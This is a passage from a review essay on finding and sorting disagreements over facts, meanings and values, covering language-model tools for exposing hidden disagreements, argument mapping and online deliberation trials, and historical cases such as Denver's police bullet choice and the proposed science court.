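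Three philosophy students and 52 other participants evaluated the system, mainly for clarity and usability. The larger group rated their understanding of the disagreement analysis at 4.07 out of 5. People can understand an explanation that is wrong, however, and the developers left checking the explanations' correctness to future work. The three students also rated how important 16 political dimensions were to each worldview. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the system's scores (0.33), but the students also disagreed with each other, by at least five points on a ten-point scale in 39% of cases.

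### Letting the participants' answers show the disagreement

*Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which people think they have agreed, and avoids relying on a model's verdict. In one example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before debugging a system, and the engineer says yes. The lead means an old program written in Lua, but the engineer spends the week on its modern successor, PyTorch, and nothing in their conversation reveals the misunderstanding.

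In this method, a model reads the transcript and writes a few multiple-choice questions about what the participants think they agreed on. The participants answer separately. If two of them pick different answers, they may have a hidden disagreement. The participants then say whether they really disagree or whether the difference has another cause, such as badly worded options.

The answer options a model offers with a question can determine whether the question reveals a disagreement. In one simulated meeting, two colleagues at a company that looks for insider trading agree to "refresh the graph". One means running the existing process on recent data, and the other means changing how the graph represents connections. GPT-5.4 asked what they expected to change but offered "both" as an answer, and both colleagues chose it. A smaller model that Liu and colleagues had trained for the task offered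 options that separated the two meanings, which revealed the disagreement.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 write 300 test meetings, each with a few planted disagreements, and had another model play the participants. The scores below combine the share of questions that exposed a planted disagreement with the share of planted disagreements that were exposed. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | Asked to list disagreements | Writing questions | Writing questions, with access to private notes |
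|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.2 | 49.5 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8 | 43.0 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3 | 28.0 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | not reported | 51.8 | not reported |

All nine untrained models scored better by writing questions than by listing disagreements. But even the best model missed about 42% of the planted disagreements, and more than half of its questions exposed nothing new. Access to the private notes, which set out each participant's goals and unstated assumptions, affected scores far more than the choice of model. This is partly because the notes came from the same step that planted the disagreements, so they contain much of the answer. Still, a small model with the notes easily beat every larger model without them, which suggests that the main obstacle is missing information about what people want and assume.

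Liu and colleagues then tried the method on 18 real work meetings with 43 participants. The trained model found an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that nobody had voiced, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4. Those figures count a disagreement as real if at least one participant confirmed it. If a majority had to confirm it, the trained model's average was 1.89, and if everyone did, it was 1.22. The lenient rule is defensible because sometimes only the person with the unusual interpretation can recognise the problem.

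### Values are missing from the test

The hidden disagreements fell into six main types. The table shows each type's share in the test meetings and the real ones, followed by the percentage of planted disagreements that two models found.

| What the participants differed over | Test meetings | Real meetings | Found by trained model | Found by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard for judging whether they had met a shared goal | 23.3% | 31.9% | 65.4% | 67.1% |
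| How to carry out the task | 13.3% | 20.7% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| What a word means | 24.2% | 18.1% | 49.1% | 61.5% |
| What the task includes | 18.2% | 16.4% | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| What everyone already knows or has decided | 4.8% | 7.8% | 56.9% | 51.7% |
| Which particular thing someone means | 15.8% | 2.6% | 37.4% | 35.8% |

A minority of the disputes were about the meaning of a word, and searching for ambiguous words worked poorly. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 pick the four most ambiguous expressions in each meeting and ask about those, its score fell from 49.5 to 9.7.

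The table has no type for disagreements about values or jurisdiction. The model that wrote the test meetings had instructions to avoid cases in which people differ only about what matters more, so the scores are little guide to how well a model would detect a conflict of values. The closest type is a disagreement over standards, which was also the most common type in real meetings. The hospital's management and the patients' representative may both say that the tool must be safe but have different ideas of what is safe enough. That is partly a question of values, but it would be classed with disputes over when a piece of software is finished.

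The paper also offers some evidence that finding the disagreement improves the result. Liu and colleagues gave teams of AI agents 65 problems in which each agent had part of the information needed. After the agents talked, a model wrote questions for them, and if their answers differed, they discussed the difference before deciding.

| Procedure | Problems solved out of 65 | Average extra rounds of discussion |
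|---|---|---|
| Discussion only | 16 | 0 |
| Agents look for hidden disagreements themselves | 17 | 7.45 |
| Questions from untrained Qwen3-8B | 18 | 1.57 |
| Questions from the trained model | 23 | 1.74 |

Longer discussion can't explain the gain, because the agents that talked most gained almost nothing. This comparison helps assess the outcome claim, but the numbers are small and nobody labelled the disagreements by type. The agents also shared a goal, and every problem had a correct answer.

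### Predicting what would change someone's mind

A good label should help predict what would change a person's mind, but models make such predictions poorly. Chen and colleagues took 3,016 pairs of replies to ChangeMyView posts. The post's writer had credited one reply in each pair, but not the other, with changing their mind. Eight models played the writer and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their agreement with the real writers ranged from 0.079 to 0.178 on Cohen's kappa. The models agreed with one another more closely, at 0.190 to 0.548, which is a reason not to treat agreement between models as a sign of accuracy.

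The models did about equally badly on claims of fact, value and policy. This result isn't evidence against the remedy claim, because the study measured whether the gap between models and people depends on the type of claim. To test the remedy claim, it would have to show which kind of reply worked best for each type of claim. The researchers labeled the replies by whether they appealed to reason, emotion or credibility, but they report those results separately from the results by type of claim.

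The models seem to underestimate emotional appeals. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded people 42% of the time, while the models predicted 24% on average. Only about 1% of replies were of this kind, so the estimate is rough. If the patients' representative told the story of one person whom a hospital had turned away, a model might underestimate the story's effect on the others in the room.

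All eight models were also harder to persuade when the researchers asked them to predict the writer's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the writer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted too many replies as the writer and rejected too many as an observer. A model's prediction of whether the nurse would accept a good trial result might likewise depend on whether it is asked to play the nurse or describe the nurse.

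### Where a first sort would go wrong

Models would probably sort the hospital's objections fairly well if all four people gave their real reasons in full. In practice, people often leave their values unstated, and someone has to infer them. Koçak and colleagues argue that their system recovers such premises, and that the long collaboration on AI risk, where people had every chance to state their values, also found mainly causal and predictive disagreements. But the system fills the gaps by assuming that the speaker's argument makes sense, so it will tend to supply whatever value completes the argument, often one that everybody shares.

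The system may have missed a disagreement about values in the exchange between LeCun and Yampolskiy. It extracted 23 premises from their arguments and labelled none of them as a value. The researchers comment that both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, which is surely true. But a person could believe both that the risks are manageable and that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, so the two men may also disagree about how much risk is worth taking for the benefits of AI. If they do, the list of three roots leaves that out.

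At the hospital, the patients' representative might say that people sent home will get worse with nobody watching them. A model would reasonably classify this as a forecast and recommend a trial with careful follow-up, because the statement doesn't reveal that the representative would object even if every patient recovered. The official might say that the hospital hasn't shown the tool to be safe. A model would probably recommend more evidence, though the official's real objection is that the hospital should not be the judge of safety. If the nurse talks only about missed emergencies, the model has no evidence of the nurse's fear of job cuts.

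All these mistakes lean towards calling a dispute factual, because facts are what people say aloud. They would also favour the management, which has the data. Taking the majority view of several models would not correct this if they all work from the same incomplete statements. *Decoding cultural conflicts* (Koçak, Puranam and Yegin, 2023) argues that resolving a conflict should start with a diagnosis, but this approach depends on the diagnosis being right.

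It would be safer to have the model write a question and let the parties sort themselves by their answers, so that the model doesn't have to guess at their values. The hospital could ask everyone separately what they would want if a year-long trial showed that the tool missed fewer emergencies than the nurses did. The options might be to adopt it, adopt it only if a doctor reviews every decision to send a patient home, reject it anyway, or leave the decision to the regulator. The four objectors might well choose four different answers.

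This would work only if people answered honestly, and the nurse might not if only management saw the answers. Liu and colleagues recommend getting everyone's consent, showing all participants the results, and never using them to evaluate staff. They also advise treating a difference in answers as a reason to talk, since a bad question can lead two people to pick different options.

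## Does mapping arguments show people where they disagree?

People discussing their different answers soon have many claims to keep track of. An argument map lays out these claims in a diagram, usually with boxes and arrows. The conclusion goes at the top, the reasons for and against it go underneath, and each of those can have its own reasons and objections.

Twardy's *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* explains the rules of one version of argument mapping. A reason is a group of claims that support a conclusion only when taken together. "Socrates is human" supports "Socrates is mortal" only with the help of "all humans are mortal", so the two claims share an arrow. Students' most common mistake is to draw such claims as separate reasons. The distinction matters in a dispute because an opponent can defeat a reason by refuting any claim in it, but has to defeat separate reasons one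 at a time.

In an argument map, claims that the speaker left unstated go in brackets. Students find them with the "Rabbit Rule": you can't conclude something about rabbits if you haven't been talking about rabbits, so every meaningful term in a conclusion must also appear in each reason for it. Suppose an editorial argues that Australia should open safe injecting rooms because they would cut heroin deaths. The reason contains no "should", so the missing claim is that Australia should cut those deaths if it can do so without other significant social harms. The rule therefore helps reveal values, which speakers often leave unstated. But it takes practice, and Twardy's students often failed to apply it during the first half of the semester.

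Part of the hospital's dispute would look like this:

- The hospital should let the tool send some patients home.
  - Reason: The tool would shorten waits. [The hospital should accept some missed cases in return for shorter waits.]
    - Objection to the bracketed claim: No hospital should turn a sick person away before a human has looked at them.
  - Objection: The tool will miss more emergencies than the nurses do. [The hospital should not use a tool that misses more.]
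    - Objection to the first claim: In a trial, the tool missed fewer.

The management's trial is on the nurse's branch, so readers can see from the map that it does not answer the representative's objection. Without the first bracket, that objection would attach directly to the conclusion, and readers could not see which part of the management's case the representative denies.

The map does not show what would change anyone's mind. The nurse's objection looks the same whether the nurse would drop it after a good trial or is really worried about jobs. Some software lets users draw thicker lines for stronger reasons, but they still have to say how strong their reasons are.

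### Maps that begin with a question

The regulator's official is hard to place on this map. The official's claim that "the hospital may not decide this alone" would look like an objection to the tool, although the official has no settled view of it.

An issue-based map handles this better. The planning theorists Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed the idea in 1970 as IBIS, short for issue-based information system. An IBIS map starts with a question, lists possible answers, and attaches arguments for and against each answer. Any of these can raise a new question. Kunz and Rittel also distinguished questions about what is true, what should be true, why something is true, and whether a method suits its purpose.

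An IBIS map can include "Who should decide?" as a separate question, with the hospital, the regulator and the patient as possible answers, and "What counts as a missed emergency?" as another. This makes it closer to stasis theory than a map of reasons for one conclusion is. But people can add as many questions as they like, and IBIS has no rule for finding the one on which the decision depends.

### What students gain from mapping

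Most of the evidence for argument mapping comes from university courses. Philosophers at Monash University in Australia agreed to compare their teaching with that of Tim van Gelder, who had built a course around mapping software at the nearby University of Melbourne. Van Gelder's students improved far more. Twardy, a sceptical newcomer from Monash, then took over the lectures to find out whether van Gelder's enthusiasm for his own method explained the difference.

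Twardy's class of about 135 students gained 0.72 standard deviations on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test over the semester. Van Gelder's own classes had gained about 0.8, and other courses typically gained about 0.3. Van Gelder taught two of the nine discussion groups in Twardy's class, so the study did not fully test whether the method works without him. It also had no control group, and the classes being compared differed in ability, motivation and many other ways.

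Later summaries are also favourable, but their writers were not neutral. Van Gelder's *Using argument mapping to improve critical thinking skills* (2015) describes teaching with maps as promising. *An Accessible and User-Friendly Argument Mapping App* (Daily Nous, 2023), a post presenting a mapping app, reports gains of about 0.7 for a semester of mapping and 0.38 for a course mixing philosophy with critical thinking.

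*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) tested a 12-week seminar in which first-year students at Princeton mapped arguments from philosophy papers. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 students took the seminar. The control group was 56 other first-years, recruited where possible from students who had wanted a place. On logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, the seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and the control group by about 0.5, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. The seminar students had started slightly lower, and adjusting for this reduced their advantage to about 1.5 questions.

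In a second comparison, a grader who did not know which students had taken the seminar marked 15 essays by seminar students and 44 by students on a large lecture course. The seminar students' essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher overall, and the gap was largest in how well the students understood the arguments.

The diagrams may not explain all of the improvement. Seminar students worked in small groups, received individual feedback every week, and spent more than five hours a week on problem sets, while the control students had no training in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the maps from that of so much practice. They also point out that in studies using both tests, gains were a third as large on the law school questions as on the California test, which is a reason for caution about Twardy's figure.

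All of these studies measure how well individuals reason, mostly about other people's texts. None tests whether two people who disagree can find their point of disagreement or resolve it. Students who understand an argument better may also be better at seeing where they disagree with it, but the essays did not measure that.

### Arguing on a map instead of in a forum

Groups have tried mapping their own disputes with the Deliberatorium, an online system by Mark Klein of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It uses an IBIS-style map where each post must make a single point in the right place. *Mediating debate through on-line large-scale argumentation* (Iandoli and Zollo, 2010) describes an early field test in which 160 people built a map of about 5,000 posts in three weeks. They covered the topic quickly but needed a lot of help from moderators. They also did much of their talking outside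 the map, possibly because its format got in the way of conversation.

Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015) describes in detail the most informative comparison, which took place in Italy in 2012 among online supporters of the Democratic Party. The researchers randomly divided 640 people into four groups of 160. Two groups discussed electoral reform in an ordinary forum and two on an argument map. Over three weeks, 373 people logged in and 194 posted.

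| | Forum | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 290 | 78 |
| Arguments per idea | Less than half as many as on the map | More than twice as many as in the forum |
| Hours of moderation | 3 | 42 |
| Hours spent turning the discussion into a map afterwards | 160 | 0 |

People using the map proposed fewer ideas than people using the forum but argued more about each one. The forum had nearly four times as many ideas, so it may still have produced more arguments in total. The map appears to take less work overall, at 42 hours against the forum's 163, but only if someone wants an organised record at the end. If the group just wants to talk, the map takes 14 times as much moderation, although moderators did most of that work in the first week, while people were learning the system.

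Reports on the trial differ on how people took to the map. *Supporting large groups in e-deliberation through online argumentation platforms* (Calabretta, 2014) found that the map did not significantly change how active people were or whether they stayed. *Supporting argumentation in online political debate* (Calabretta, 2018) found that the forum produced more activity and that its users thought they had collaborated better. Klein, Spada and Paulson found the map less intuitive but reported more interactions on it and a more respectful tone. The conflict may come partly from what each report counts, since map users viewed and rated each other's posts more, while forum users contributed more ideas.

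A larger trial, described in *The Medium is the Message* (Klein, 2025), compared the tone of discussions in a forum and in the Deliberatorium. Two groups of more than 400 people each, nearly all in Britain, discussed eight newspaper articles on subjects such as vaccine hesitancy. Each group used one of the platforms, and neither had moderators. Google's software for detecting rude or disrespectful comments gave the 915 forum posts an average score of 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the 812 map posts 0.14. Posts scoring above 0.3 were twice as common in the forum. In the published version, Klein and Majdoubi (2024) attribute the difference to competition for attention. They argue that people in a forum have to be more extreme than others to get noticed, whereas a map shows each point once, beside the others on the same question.

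That explanation is plausible, but a format that allows only questions, answers and arguments also leaves less room for insults. The software also easily misses hostility. It gave a score of only 0.04 to a sarcastic remark about someone being a "quote unquote expert". People using the map may have been just as hostile but expressed it differently.

Politeness and detailed argument might both help people see where they disagree, but neither is evidence that they saw it. *Designing online collaboration for the individual and social good* (Quinto, 2021) comes closer to measuring this, because it includes mutual understanding among several measures of users' experience. It compared versions of a discussion platform with different visual aids. Adding aids improved the experience up to a point, then made it worse.

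A direct test would check whether people in both conditions could state the other side's main objection to that side's satisfaction. No trial of the Deliberatorium appears to have reported such a test. The Italian participants would not have been ideal, since they all supported the same party.

### Merging two people's maps

A map could also help people find a proposal that they can both live with. Cavatorta and Rago (2026), in *Argumentation for Common Ground*, propose a way to calculate this, which they developed for peace negotiations between Israelis and Palestinians:

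1. List the possible clauses of an agreement. Every combination of clauses is a proposal, and the proposal with no clauses is the status quo.
2. Draw a graph for each person. The person's view of a clause supports the proposals that fit it and attacks the ones that don't. The person's reasons support or attack those views.
3. Give each argument a starting score from 0 to 1. Reasons start with a score for how acceptable they are, while views and proposals start at 0.5, which is neutral.
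4. Work upwards from the reasons, adjusting each score for the arguments that bear on it.
5. Merge the graphs, so that both people's views bear on the same proposals. Any proposal that scores above 0.5 is in the "zone of possible agreement".

To adjust a score b, take the total strength of an argument's supporters and subtract the total strength of its attackers. If the result, E, is positive or zero, the new score is

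b + (1 − b) × E² / (1 + E²)

and if E is negative, it is

b − b × E² / (1 + E²).

Suppose the only clause is adopting the hospital's tool. The management supports it because it would shorten waits, and gives that reason the full score of 1. The management's view has a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.75. The representative opposes it because no hospital should turn a sick person away unseen, and gives that reason a score of 1. But the representative concedes, with a score of 0.5, that long waits harm patients too. This leaves E at 0.5, so the representative's view has a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.6.

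In the merged graph, one argument supports adoption (0.75) and one attacks it (0.6). E is 0.15, and adoption scores about 0.511.

| Proposal | Management's graph | Representative's graph | Merged graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the tool | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.511 |
| Keep the status quo | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.489 |

Adoption is in the zone of possible agreement even though the representative still opposes it. The merged score measures whether the combined reasons favour a proposal, not whether each person would accept it.

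The same thing happens in Cavatorta and Rago's own example. An Israeli wants Palestinians to recognise Israel and doesn't want a freeze on settlement building, while a Palestinian wants the reverse. Each has some sympathy for the other's demand. The merged graph ranks a deal containing both clauses first. This is a success for the method, because both people rank that deal second and it scores above 0.5 in each person's graph. But the zone also includes recognition without a freeze, which the Palestinian ranks last. A stricter rule, requiring a proposal to score above 0.5 in every person's graph, would keep the first deal and drop the second. In the hospital example it would leave no proposals, which is a fair result for a dispute with only two options.

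The method also puts candid people at a disadvantage. If the representative had not admitted that long waits do harm, both views would have had a strength of 0.75, adoption would have scored exactly 0.5, and the zone would have been empty. Cavatorta and Rago recognise the problem and assume for now that people give their true opinions.

The paper's main theorem covers two people, or two groups whose members all think alike. A proposal is in the zone if its supporters in the merged graph are stronger than its attackers, and outside it if the attackers are at least as strong. The supporters are stronger if every attacker can be matched with a different supporter that is at least as strong, but not the other way round. If two moderate supporters face one strong attacker and one weak one, the matching fails in both directions and the theorem doesn't apply, although the formula still produces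 a score.

The theorem requires a scoring formula with two properties. Evenly matched support and attack must leave a score unchanged, and strengthening a supporter must always raise it. The theorem therefore shows that the calculation behaves sensibly given the graphs, but not that the graphs are right or that anyone would sign the resulting deal. The method also assumes that everyone is either for or against each clause, and that one person's 0.75 means the same as another's. It treats all reasons alike, so a forecast about waiting times can cancel out a principle about how to treat the sick.

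Cavatorta and Rago tried the method on an earlier survey in which 1,152 Israelis and 1,152 Palestinians ranked possible peace deals. The method's ranking of 64 deals had a correlation of 0.448 with the ranking based on people's answers. It put 63 deals above the status quo, and a majority of the two populations combined supported 55 of those (87.3%). But a majority supported 56 of the 64 deals, so approving all of them would have been right 87.5% of the time. The survey hadn't recorded people's reasons, so the researchers estimated the strength of views on each clause directly from the survey results, which left the part of the method that uses reasons untested.

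### Can a language model draw the map?

Language models could do much of the work of mapping arguments. In a second experiment, Cavatorta and Rago had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 search opinion-poll reports for Israeli and Palestinian reasons for and against each clause. It found 29 usable reasons, which people checked against the original reports. *A Hybrid Human-AI Approach for Argument Map Creation From Transcripts* (Anastasiou and De Liddo, 2024) describes a similar division of work, in which models draft maps from records of discussions and people correct them.

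People still have reason to check the models' work. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly classified about 92% of the arguments in one standard collection and 78% in another. But current models have trouble with implied criticism and with arguments that are complex in structure, which are the cases where a map would be most useful.

Other systems try to identify the points of disagreement directly. Plenz, Heinisch and colleagues (2025), in *From Argumentation to Deliberation*, break a topic into narrower subjects and have a model judge whether each argument is for, against or neutral on each one. In their example, two people argue about banning hunting. They disagree about hunting for food, but both oppose trophy hunting and both favour sustainability. Only one of them takes a position on eating meat, so they neither agree nor disagree about it. The researchers suggest that the two might accept a ban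 on trophy hunting and a limit on other hunting. Unlike the merged score, this comparison shows each person's position.

Huntsman's (2025) system, described in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, uses a model to extract the main claims from a text and rate how well pairs of them fit together. It then divides the claims into two groups so that, as far as possible, claims that clash are in different groups.

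Huntsman applied this to the public argument between Donald Trump, J. D. Vance and Volodymyr Zelenskyy at the White House in February 2025. Six of the claims were about ending the war in Ukraine, and they formed two groups. One group contained the claims that diplomacy was the best route to peace, that hostility towards Vladimir Putin would hinder it, and that a ceasefire should come first. The other contained the claims that Russia had repeatedly broken agreements, that earlier diplomacy had failed because of this, and that a ceasefire without guarantees was therefore meaningless. This is a reasonable picture of the dispute. Huntsman then accepts the whole second group because it includes a claim about Russia's past conduct that he regards as established. But the other claims in the group could still be false, even if they fit together with a true one.

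The groups don't always match the speakers. In Thucydides's account of the negotiations between Athens and the small island of Melos, the Athenians warn that hope is risky for the weak. The system grouped this warning with the Melians' claims, and it grouped with the Athenians' claims a Melian warning that Athens would make new enemies. Huntsman finds this revealing because Athens later conquered Melos and then lost its war with Sparta. It might equally be a model error, and the example offers no way to tell.

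Even a map that correctly shows where people divide may not show what kind of disagreement they have. For example, some people want a ceasefire first and others want guarantees first. The two groups may disagree about whether Russia would keep to a ceasefire. Or they may agree that it probably wouldn't, but disagree about whether a few months without fighting would be worth the risk.

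## Have human groups done better by sorting their questions first?

Hardly anyone has tested this directly. A few groups have separated facts from values before making a decision, most famously in a dispute over police bullets in Denver. In some negotiation experiments, people discussed their values first. Larger studies of public deliberation measured whether people's views had become better organised afterwards, but did not sort the questions first.

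### Choosing a bullet in Denver

In 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed handgun bullets with hollow-point ones, which flatten on impact. They said the old bullets too often left a wounded person able to fire back. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that the new bullets were outlawed "dum-dums" and caused far worse injuries. The city held public hearings, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support.

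Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, describes how the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman helped to settle the matter. They noticed that everyone was arguing for one bullet or another, so officials were acting as amateur ballistics experts while the experts were in effect making policy. They divided the work as follows:

1. Policymakers named the effects they cared about. These were stopping effectiveness (the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the chance of serious injury and the chance of harm to bystanders.
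2. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each effect.
3. Policymakers tried to agree on how much each effect should count. They couldn't, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights.
4. A formula combined the weights with the ratings to give each bullet a score.

This led them to a bullet that had more stopping effectiveness than the standard one and was less likely to injure anyone than either the standard bullet or the one the police had recommended. The City Council and all the other parties accepted it, and the police began using it.

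According to the experts' ratings, a bullet's stopping effectiveness depends mostly on the width of the entry wound, while serious injury and harm to bystanders depend mostly on how far the bullet penetrates. A bullet could therefore stop people better without injuring them worse or doing more harm to bystanders. The two sides had argued as if better stopping had to mean worse injury.

This meant that people could disagree about values and still choose the same bullet. Suppose the experts had rated three bullets out of 100 (these numbers are invented):

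| | Stopping effectiveness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bullet | 30 | 40 |
| Hollow-point bullet | 80 | 30 |
| Third bullet | 60 | 70 |

If stopping effectiveness has a weight of w and safety has the rest, the third bullet scores 60w + 70(1 − w) and the hollow-point scores 80w + 30(1 − w). The third bullet scores higher whenever w is below two-thirds, so someone who gives stopping effectiveness 20% of the weight and someone who gives it 60% would both prefer the third bullet.

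In the real case, Dawes notes, any choice of weights would have picked one of eight bullets, because every other bullet was inferior to another bullet in the set. The weights still mattered for choosing among the eight. Equal weights were less neutral than they sound, because the two kinds of harm rose and fell together almost exactly, so counting them separately gave harm about twice the weight of stopping effectiveness.

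The Denver case shows that people can separate facts from values in a heated dispute and accept the result. It is much weaker evidence that they accepted the result because of the separation. Hammond and Adelman were also outsiders with no stake in the dispute, and they found a bullet that neither side had been arguing about. Either might have been enough, and there is no second city that had the same dispute without the sorting step to compare with Denver. Denver was also lucky that such a bullet existed. If the patients' representative objects to any tool that sends people home unseen, better ratings of the available tools will not produce one that everybody accepts.

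According to Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, one lesson Adelman later drew from this and similar cases was that policymakers should be responsible for value judgements and technical experts for factual ones. This is sensible advice once everyone accepts who the policymakers are, but it would not help the regulator's official, who disputes that.

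### A court for scientific facts

In 1967, Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran a research laboratory, proposed a more ambitious way to separate facts from values. According to Jurs's *Science Court* (2010), Kantrowitz was concerned with "mixed decisions", which combine unsettled science with political or moral questions. Governments usually took scientific advice from committees, but he thought committee members often had preconceived ideas and were not accountable to the public. He wanted a separate institution to judge the scientific part, in which the advocates and the judges would be different people.

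The sociologist Allan Mazur came up with nearly the same idea a few years later. In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) explains that scientist-judges could decide whether a given dose of radiation would cause a certain number of cancers, but they had no special wisdom about how many cancers people should accept in return for electricity.

In 1976, a White House task force that included both men designed a procedure in which scientists on each side would submit factual claims and a referee would find out which ones both sides accepted. The two sides would then argue about the rest before scientists from neighbouring fields, with a form of cross-examination. *Science Court Experiment*, a description of the plan, specifies that the court would make no policy recommendations.

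About 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Virginia that year. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, its best-known critic, came to support testing it, as did the leaders of the major scientific societies. But within days of their endorsement in January 1977, Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, and the new administration had other priorities. Other critics thought the court naive, authoritarian or unnecessary, and the name "science court", which a journalist had made up, reminded people of Galileo's trial. Supporters hoped to use the court in a dispute over a power line in Minnesota but never did, and by 1980 nobody was seriously considering the plan.

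### What the small trials found

Mazur did test the referee's role, in a 1970s dispute in New York State over whether the electromagnetic fields around new high-voltage power lines endangered health. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) describes an exchange of letters that Mazur arranged between Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, who thought the lines might be dangerous, and four experts who did not. The two sides had been opponents for three years with almost no direct contact.

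Marino and Becker's first list had three claims: that such fields can cause biological effects in people, that the fields from these lines probably would, and that nobody could show that such effects were harmless. Most of the other experts complained that the claims were too vague to test. To refute the first, for example, they would have had to rule out every possible effect.

According to the revised list, people who spent as little as five years in the field of one type of line would differ from other people in growth, stress, behaviour, and the working of the heart and nervous system. The list included examples of how to measure each difference. Two of the opposing experts now found the claims specific enough to disagree with. A third still thought them almost impossible to judge, and asked for exact field strengths and a complete list of measurements. The exchange also cleared up Marino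 and Becker's mistaken belief that one opponent considered biological effects impossible, which he denied.

The experts who considered the lines safe then refused to go on to a debate. One worried that a hearing would give Marino's arguments credibility they didn't deserve. Mazur says that every time anyone tried a procedure like this, the side that was losing the political fight wanted to take part and the side that was winning had to be talked into it. The hospital's management might be just as reluctant to separate the questions if it expects its tool to be approved anyway.

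Kantrowitz later held a few hearings at universities, on subjects such as the chemicals that leaked into the Love Canal neighbourhood in New York State and the "Star Wars" missile defence system. From all these trials, Mazur concluded that opposing experts disagree about fewer facts than they think. Nobody could ever resolve the remaining disagreements with existing data. Judges would therefore have had little to do, and Mazur came to think that the court should drop them and keep the referee. The useful product was a list of the facts both sides accepted and a shorter list of those they still disputed.

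These trials are fairly good evidence for a modest version of the sorting claim, since hostile experts could agree on which factual claims divided them. But the trials did not test whether policymakers make better decisions when given a list of those claims.

### Who chooses the factual questions?

Critics objected that facts and values can't be separated in this way. Mazur replied that a question's wording only has to leave out the values that divide the two sides, and can keep those that everyone shares. For example, people who want to compensate the residents of Love Canal and people who don't can both ask whether the chemicals made anyone ill.

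This answers worries about wording well, but choosing which questions to ask is a separate problem. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner mentions the familiar argument that scientists make a value judgement when they select one problem over another. The usual reply is that this choice comes before the science and does not affect the findings, but the choice still affects the public debate. Opponents of the power lines also objected that the utility companies could force farmers to sell their land, and that the lines would encourage the building of nuclear power plants. A science court would have reported only on health. If it had found no danger, many people would probably have taken that as approval of the lines. Mazur and colleagues expected such a report to shift political power towards the companies.

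Values also affect how much evidence is enough. Mazur and his colleagues imagine a study in which people exposed to radiation get more colon cancer, with a p-value of 0.06. The result clearly suggests that radiation caused the cancers, but it is not significant by the usual convention, which requires a p-value below 0.05. Someone who fears missing a real danger more than raising a false alarm has reason to use a less strict threshold.

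Denver's procedure handles the choice of questions better because the policymakers named the effects they cared about before the experts rated anything. The value judgement still came first, but everyone could see and dispute it. The hospital could do the same by asking all four objectors what they want to know before it designs a trial. The patients' representative might ask it to count how many people went home without anyone looking at them, which a trial designed by management might never record.

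### Do conflicts over values need a different remedy?

Neither Denver nor the science court tested whether different disputes need different remedies. Negotiation experiments come closer, usually by comparing conflicts over values with conflicts over resources, or interests, in which two people want the same money, land or time. Stasis theory has no separate type for resource conflicts, because two people can agree on every fact, definition and principle and still both want the larger share.

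Harinck and Druckman (2017), in *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, had 127 pairs of people negotiate over either resources or values. Each pair received either no intervention or one of three: affirming the other party, emphasising a shared identity, or drawing attention to transaction costs. The researchers compared joint outcomes, which measure how well the two negotiators did together.

Pairs in the value conflict generally had worse joint outcomes than pairs in the resource conflict. After other-affirmation, in which negotiators think positively about the other party, pairs in the value conflict did better than pairs in the resource conflict. This fits the remedy claim, because the effect of an intervention depended on the type of conflict. However, each of the eight combinations of conflict and intervention had only about 16 pairs, so the result needs repeating with more people.

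The experiment also doesn't test the other two claims. The researchers decided which type of conflict each pair would have, so nobody had to diagnose it. For questions of value, writers on stasis recommend remedies such as arguing about which norm should carry more weight, but thinking well of an opponent is not one of them. Thinking well of an opponent may work because people in a value conflict tend to think badly of each other, whatever they are arguing about.

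Work on how negotiators see each other fits that explanation. In Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel's *Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts* (2022), people who negotiated over values felt worse about the negotiation than people who negotiated over practical benefits, even though both groups got the same objective results. They also had less respect for the other person as an equal. Encouraging people to look for solutions that serve both sides (an "integrative mindset") counteracted both effects.

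How a remedy is delivered may also matter. In a follow-up, *Values and interests*, Harinck and Druckman made the affirmation either explicit or implicit and had the mediator either direct the negotiation or only facilitate it. Implicit affirmation with a directive mediator gave the best joint outcomes. Knowing that a dispute is about values would therefore not be enough for a mediator to decide what to do.

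The closest thing to a test of sorting questions first is a series of experiments by Daniel Druckman and others that began in 1970. *Mediating value conflicts* reports that participants discussed their conflicting values in a workshop before negotiating. This separated the value conflict from the conflict over resources and made the negotiation easier. The result is encouraging for the claim that sorting improves outcomes, but people in a workshop also get to know each other, which might help even without sorting.

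The same review describes a nearly opposite approach. When researchers played down the values in a disagreement and emphasised the interests, people felt less personally involved and saw more common ground. At the hospital, that might mean discussing waiting times and staffing instead of what the hospital owes to the sick. The nurse might welcome this, but the patients' representative could reasonably see it as avoiding the objection.

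### Agreeing on what is at issue

If a value conflict does not end in agreement, the group may still have made progress. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, distinguish three kinds of meta-consensus:

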